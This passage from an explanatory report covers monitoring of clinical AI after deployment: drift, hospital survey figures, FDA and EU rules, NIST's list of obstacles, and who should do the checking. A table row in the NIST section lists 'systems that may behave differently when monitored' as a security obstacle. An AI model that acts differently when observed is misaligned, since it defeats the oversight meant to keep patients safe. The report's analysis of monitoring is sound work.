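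Other hospitals have reported what they did after an alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review from July 2026, cites one programme that changed the rules for which cases went to a model, fixed faults and eventually replaced the model. Another had a second reader review cases, looked for the root cause and continued monitoring after the update. Elsewhere, researchers used monitoring data to decide whether a model needed recalibration. The review also cites work in which monitoring that accounted for a model's effect on its own data could avoid harmful retraining. Alarms can therefore lead to a range of repairs, many of which leave the model unchanged, but these examples are too few and too varied to show which repair works best.

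Monitoring sometimes shows little change in performance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, another 2026 review, cites a diagnostic model for Covid-19 whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. If each quarter included 100 infected patients and 400 others, chance could move each quarter's AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, so the model's performance may not have changed.

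Detailed reports are scarce partly because regular monitoring is new. A preview of a 2026 conference session from ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, lists the lack of established evidence on monitoring AI in clinical laboratories as one of the biggest gaps in the field. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, the chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody there monitored anything, and that the first step was to check each model at least once a year. A fault that begins just after an annual check can last a year before the next one. System A's calibration had clearly worsened within six months, and the sepsis alert at Michigan became unmanageable in less than a month.

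## Surveys of monitoring practice and the rules that require it

Published estimates of the prevalence of monitoring range from 9% to 79%. The lower figure comes from public documents about medical devices in the United States, and the higher one from hospitals' answers to a survey. The two figures count different things, and neither measures the quality of the monitoring.

### The 9% figure

A review covered the public summaries for 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and 2023. It found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 9.0% of them, or about 62 devices. People often cite this figure to claim that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

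A maker could plan to re-test its model every year, or to investigate every complaint, without running a prospective study. The public summary may also omit a plan that the FDA has seen. The share of makers with some kind of plan is therefore probably higher than 9%, but the summaries don't show how much higher.

The summaries also omit more basic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that for most devices cleared up to July 2023, neither the summary nor a journal article gave the design or timing of a study. The 9% also excludes software that is not a medical device, such as models for scheduling and billing, and does not measure what hospitals do with the devices they buy.

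### What hospitals report

The best survey evidence comes from the American Hospital Association, which asks US hospitals every year about their information technology. Hospitals that use predictive models report what share of the models they have evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias (for example, whether false alerts are equally common in different groups of patients), and after launch. According to MedTech Dive, a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 answers found that 61% of these hospitals had checked accuracy and 44% had checked bias. Another count of the same year's answers found 80% and 73%.

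The two counts probably differ because they use different rules for which hospitals count as having evaluated their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same survey questions, counts a hospital only if it evaluated most or all of its models. Under that stricter rule, the second count for 2023 is close to the first.

| Hospitals with predictive AI that checked | At least a few models | Most or all models |
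|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 80% | 63% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 82% | 71% |
| Bias, 2023 | 73% | 44% |
| Bias, 2024 | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch, 2024 | 79% | 58% |

The bottom row gives the best available estimate of how many hospitals monitor their models, but it is probably too high. The survey did not define monitoring, so a hospital could answer yes whether it had looked at its alert counts once or ran sequential tests every day. One person answered for each hospital, usually the chief information officer. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models, and only about 3% said that it did not. About half of the hospitals returned the survey. Analysts can adjust for the size and ownership of those that did not, but not for a reluctance to report a lack of monitoring.

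Comparisons between hospitals are more trustworthy because all of them answered the same vague question. In 2024, 62% of hospitals in a larger system monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Among critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, 47% did. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where the lead researcher on the *Health Affairs* study works, better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that used models from outside developers.

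Hospitals now have more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey. Of these, 81% used some form of AI, and hospitals that reported any use averaged 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. The share with generative AI rose from 32% to 77% in a year. The monitoring figures above cover only predictive models, so they don't show whether anyone checks the most common use, software that writes clinical notes from recordings of patient visits.

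### What the literature describes

Hospitals rarely publish how they monitor clinical AI. For *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues screened 13,329 publications and other sources found up to November 2023, and 39 met their criteria. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described a method that someone had tested or used in a clinic. The only guideline among the 39 gave little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use.

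Most of the 39 sources used familiar measures such as sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC, and few explained why. Andersen and colleagues excluded sources that named no measure or statistical method, so they would have left out a hospital that wrote only that it "monitors performance". They also requested missing details about four papers and received one reply.

The review by Naveed and colleagues, which found nine evaluations in live use among 78 methods and tools, covers all industries. It used a different inclusion rule, under which a method qualified only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was other evidence of real use. Even so, 24 of the 78 had been evaluated only on stored data or under controlled conditions. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside the academic literature and from vendors' claims. The reviewers read only the first 200 Google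 results and excluded documents whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, so they may have missed evaluations of some commercial products.

The two reviews are compatible with a survey in which four in five hospitals say they monitor, because most of those hospitals may use methods they have never publicly described or tested. A hospital starting a monitoring programme therefore has few published methods to copy.

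### NIST's list of obstacles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a literature review and three online workshops to study the obstacles to monitoring deployed AI. It published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with 23 papers and a list of categories drafted with the help of three language models. The workshops, in April and May 2025, brought together 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the document also gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, while the literature review grew to 87 papers.

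| Category | What it checks | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable labels |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people use and understand the system | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that may behave differently when monitored |
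| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Rules that differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No agreed measures of benefit |

Drift belongs mainly to the first category. Participants in that category worried more about how to measure than about what to measure. They wanted ways to set a baseline and a threshold beyond which somebody must act. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked how to monitor drift when interventions closely follow the monitor's findings, as when a sepsis alert prompts treatment that prevents the sepsis it predicted.

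Other obstacles affect every category. Participants found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and some didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. They also described high costs, a shortage of qualified staff, pressure to release products quickly and a lack of incentives to report incidents. Rao and colleagues note that some useful methods may already exist in other fields under different names. Drift detection is arguably an example, since banks were using the population stability index long before people talked about AI monitoring.

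The document is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. NIST invited people with an interest in monitoring, and more than half of those at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. NIST took notes but made no recordings, so the quotations are near-verbatim. The document focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of AI. They leave open how often to monitor, who should do it, and whether the effort should depend on the risk.

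### What the FDA requires

A maker that retrains an authorised device may need a new authorisation from the FDA, which discourages updates. In its January 2021 action plan, the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan as a way to avoid the need for a new authorisation. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* reports that, in the same action plan, the agency also expected makers to monitor performance in real use.

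In a change control plan, the maker of a device describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan when it authorises the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. For instance, the maker of a sepsis model might commit to retraining it every year and releasing the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed test set is at least 0.70. AEGIS, the approval procedure for retrained models described earlier, is meant for this kind of use.

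Such a plan is voluntary and is mainly meant to permit changes, not to require monitoring for drift. A maker that never intends to change its model has no use for one, but still needs to know when the model stops working. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a plan reported for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The paper suggests that makers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice. The low share may also reflect timing, because the FDA did not publish its final guidance on these plans until December 2024.

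In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures and data sources to use and which signals should trigger a response. The request created no new duties, but it shows that the agency was still looking for methods more than four years after its action plan.

The FDA then hired ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. It will recruit hospitals from across the United States, analyse 12 months of data from devices they use, and publish the results in an online tool with performance dashboards. It will also test some devices in its laboratory. In the announcement, ECRI did not specify how many of the more than 1,600 AI devices authorised by the FDA the project will cover.

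Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start only then, a full year of results can't appear before spring 2028. A year covers every season, but it may be too short to show the full extent of a slow decline like the one Kopanitsa measured. Hospitals that volunteer may also be those with the best data and the most staff, so the results could look better than those of a typical hospital. The laboratory tests can't reproduce late blood results or a nurse in a dark room, but they could show how a device responds to images from different scanners, which would help to distinguish a fault in the device from a problem at one hospital.

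### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that decide on credit or job applications. According to Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, makers, which the Act calls providers, must set up a monitoring system, collect and analyse data on performance after release, and use the findings to manage risks. Organisations that use a system have lighter duties. They must monitor it according to the maker's instructions and tell the maker if they find a risk.

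Gauci, a lawyer, wrote in March 2026 that the Act "already requires" such monitoring. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Makers of medical devices must already carry out surveillance after sale under the EU's medical device rules.

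NIST's findings make the delay easier to defend. The Act requires makers to analyse performance but doesn't specify a measure, a sample size or a tolerable loss of accuracy. Gauci expects technical standards and official guidance to supply these details. Without them, a maker could formally comply by plotting the AUROC once a year, and miss a loss of calibration. But hospitals and makers can already count missing inputs and alerts, so the lack of a perfect method is a weak reason to do nothing in the meantime.

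### How strongly to respond

In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, April 2026), Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A rule that instead required the same response to every drift would waste effort on harmless changes. The paper gives the consensus view of an expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator.

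One of its examples shows why all four matter. A software update to mammography machines slightly changed the look of the images. The AI system that read them had not changed, but it flagged three times as many women for further tests. The change was sudden, its effect was large, its cause was known, and the harm fell on healthy women who were called back unnecessarily. The remedy was to reset the decision threshold for the new software version, which takes much less work than retraining. A slow rise in the women's average age that did not affect the error rate would need little more than a note in the records.

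Under the framework, people assess impact as well as the size of a statistical difference. This is the right emphasis, because the two agree poorly in experiments. The framework's definitions are less clear. Rotalinti and colleagues count a maker's decision to move the alert threshold as concept drift, although the relation between patients' data and their illness stays the same. An investigator who used the term this way might look for a medical change when only a setting had changed. Like the FUTURE-AI guideline, the framework is based on expert agreement, not on evidence of better results.

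### Who could do the checking

Each of four parties could monitor a model, and each lacks something that another has.

| Who | Sees best | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The model, its training data and planned updates | Patients' outcomes, local working practices |
| Hospital | Its own patients, outcomes, equipment and staff | Whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| Shared registry | Differences between hospitals | Causes, and hospitals that don't take part |
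| Regulator | Applications, incident reports and recalls | Gradual losses that nobody reports |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health (2026)* divides monitoring between makers, who track drift and the system's stability, and the organisations that adopt the system, which check that it fits safely into clinical work. A maker is well placed to track drift because it knows how the model works, can repair it for every customer at once, and can spread the cost of a monitoring team over hundreds of hospitals. The division is less convincing for drift that starts inside a hospital. Kopanitsa linked missing and late inputs to poor calibration, but a maker would see these problems only if the hospital sent its data. Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles to sending it, since activity logs may contain personal data and contracts may forbid sharing.

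Makers also have a commercial interest in good results, which can influence their tests even when they are honest. Epic's first sepsis model looked better in the company's own test partly because of the label Epic chose. When a maker chooses the label, the patients and the measure, its customers need some way to check those choices.

The argument for recurring local validation is that a hospital can provide that check. It has the outcomes, knows when the laboratory bought a new analyser, and can switch off an alert within days. Many hospitals also make models. In the 2025 survey, 55% of those with predictive AI used models they had developed themselves, although that figure probably includes adapted commercial models.

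The argument against relying on hospitals to monitor AI is that many lack the staff and the patients to do it well. Responsibility within a hospital can also be unclear. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Only 41% included IT staff, who are often the first able to see that a data feed has slowed down. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each can also assume that another is monitoring the system.

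The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, planned in 2025 to add monitoring results to its national registry of model descriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Health systems would report how a model performs on their own patients, using the same measures, so that hospitals could compare results. They would also need to use the same definition of the outcome, because the results for Epic's model varied with the definition of sepsis.

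Pooling helps most with faults that affect every hospital. A critical access hospital would need about 21 months, as calculated earlier, to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, while twenty such hospitals together would need about one month. But if the fall happened at only one of the twenty, the pooled sensitivity would drop by half a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 75,000 cases. The registry would also have to compare the hospitals with one another, and the small ones would again have too few cases.

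The registry's 11 founding members include Stanford Medicine, the Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, which are far from typical. Hospitals with poor results may prefer not to report them. The coalition's "stamp of approval" could also mislead buyers, since a vendor earns it by filling out the model description correctly, without having to show that the model works. The coalition plans to help hospitals with fewer resources, which would gain most. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research (2026)*, the result of a workshop, proposes that hospitals and academic centres run the monitoring platforms, regulators set expectations, and developers supply the technical connections.

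Only a regulator can force a maker to share data or withdraw a product. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2025 that the FDA lacked the ability to assess how models perform after authorisation, a gap the ECRI contract may begin to close. Until now the agency has relied heavily on reports of individual incidents. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of these reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The reports also omitted details that may matter most for distribution shift, such as where a model's training data came from and whom the data represented.

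Better forms would solve only part of this problem, because drift seldom looks like an incident. Suppose a hospital has 50 patients with sepsis a month, and its model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The model then misses 15 cases a month instead of 10. Each miss looks like the ones staff have always seen, so nobody has a reason to report it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that only 5.2% of cleared AI devices had reports of adverse events and that makers recalled only 5.8%. These low rates are therefore weak evidence that the rest work well.

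The mammography update shows how the four could work together. The clinic could see its recalls triple within weeks, but might have attributed the rise to its patients or radiologists. The AI system's maker could have recognised the altered images if the clinic had sent some. A registry that recorded software versions could have shown the same jump at every clinic with the new version and at no others. A regulator could require scanner manufacturers to announce such updates in advance, so that clinics could test the AI system on a few hundred new images before using it on patients.
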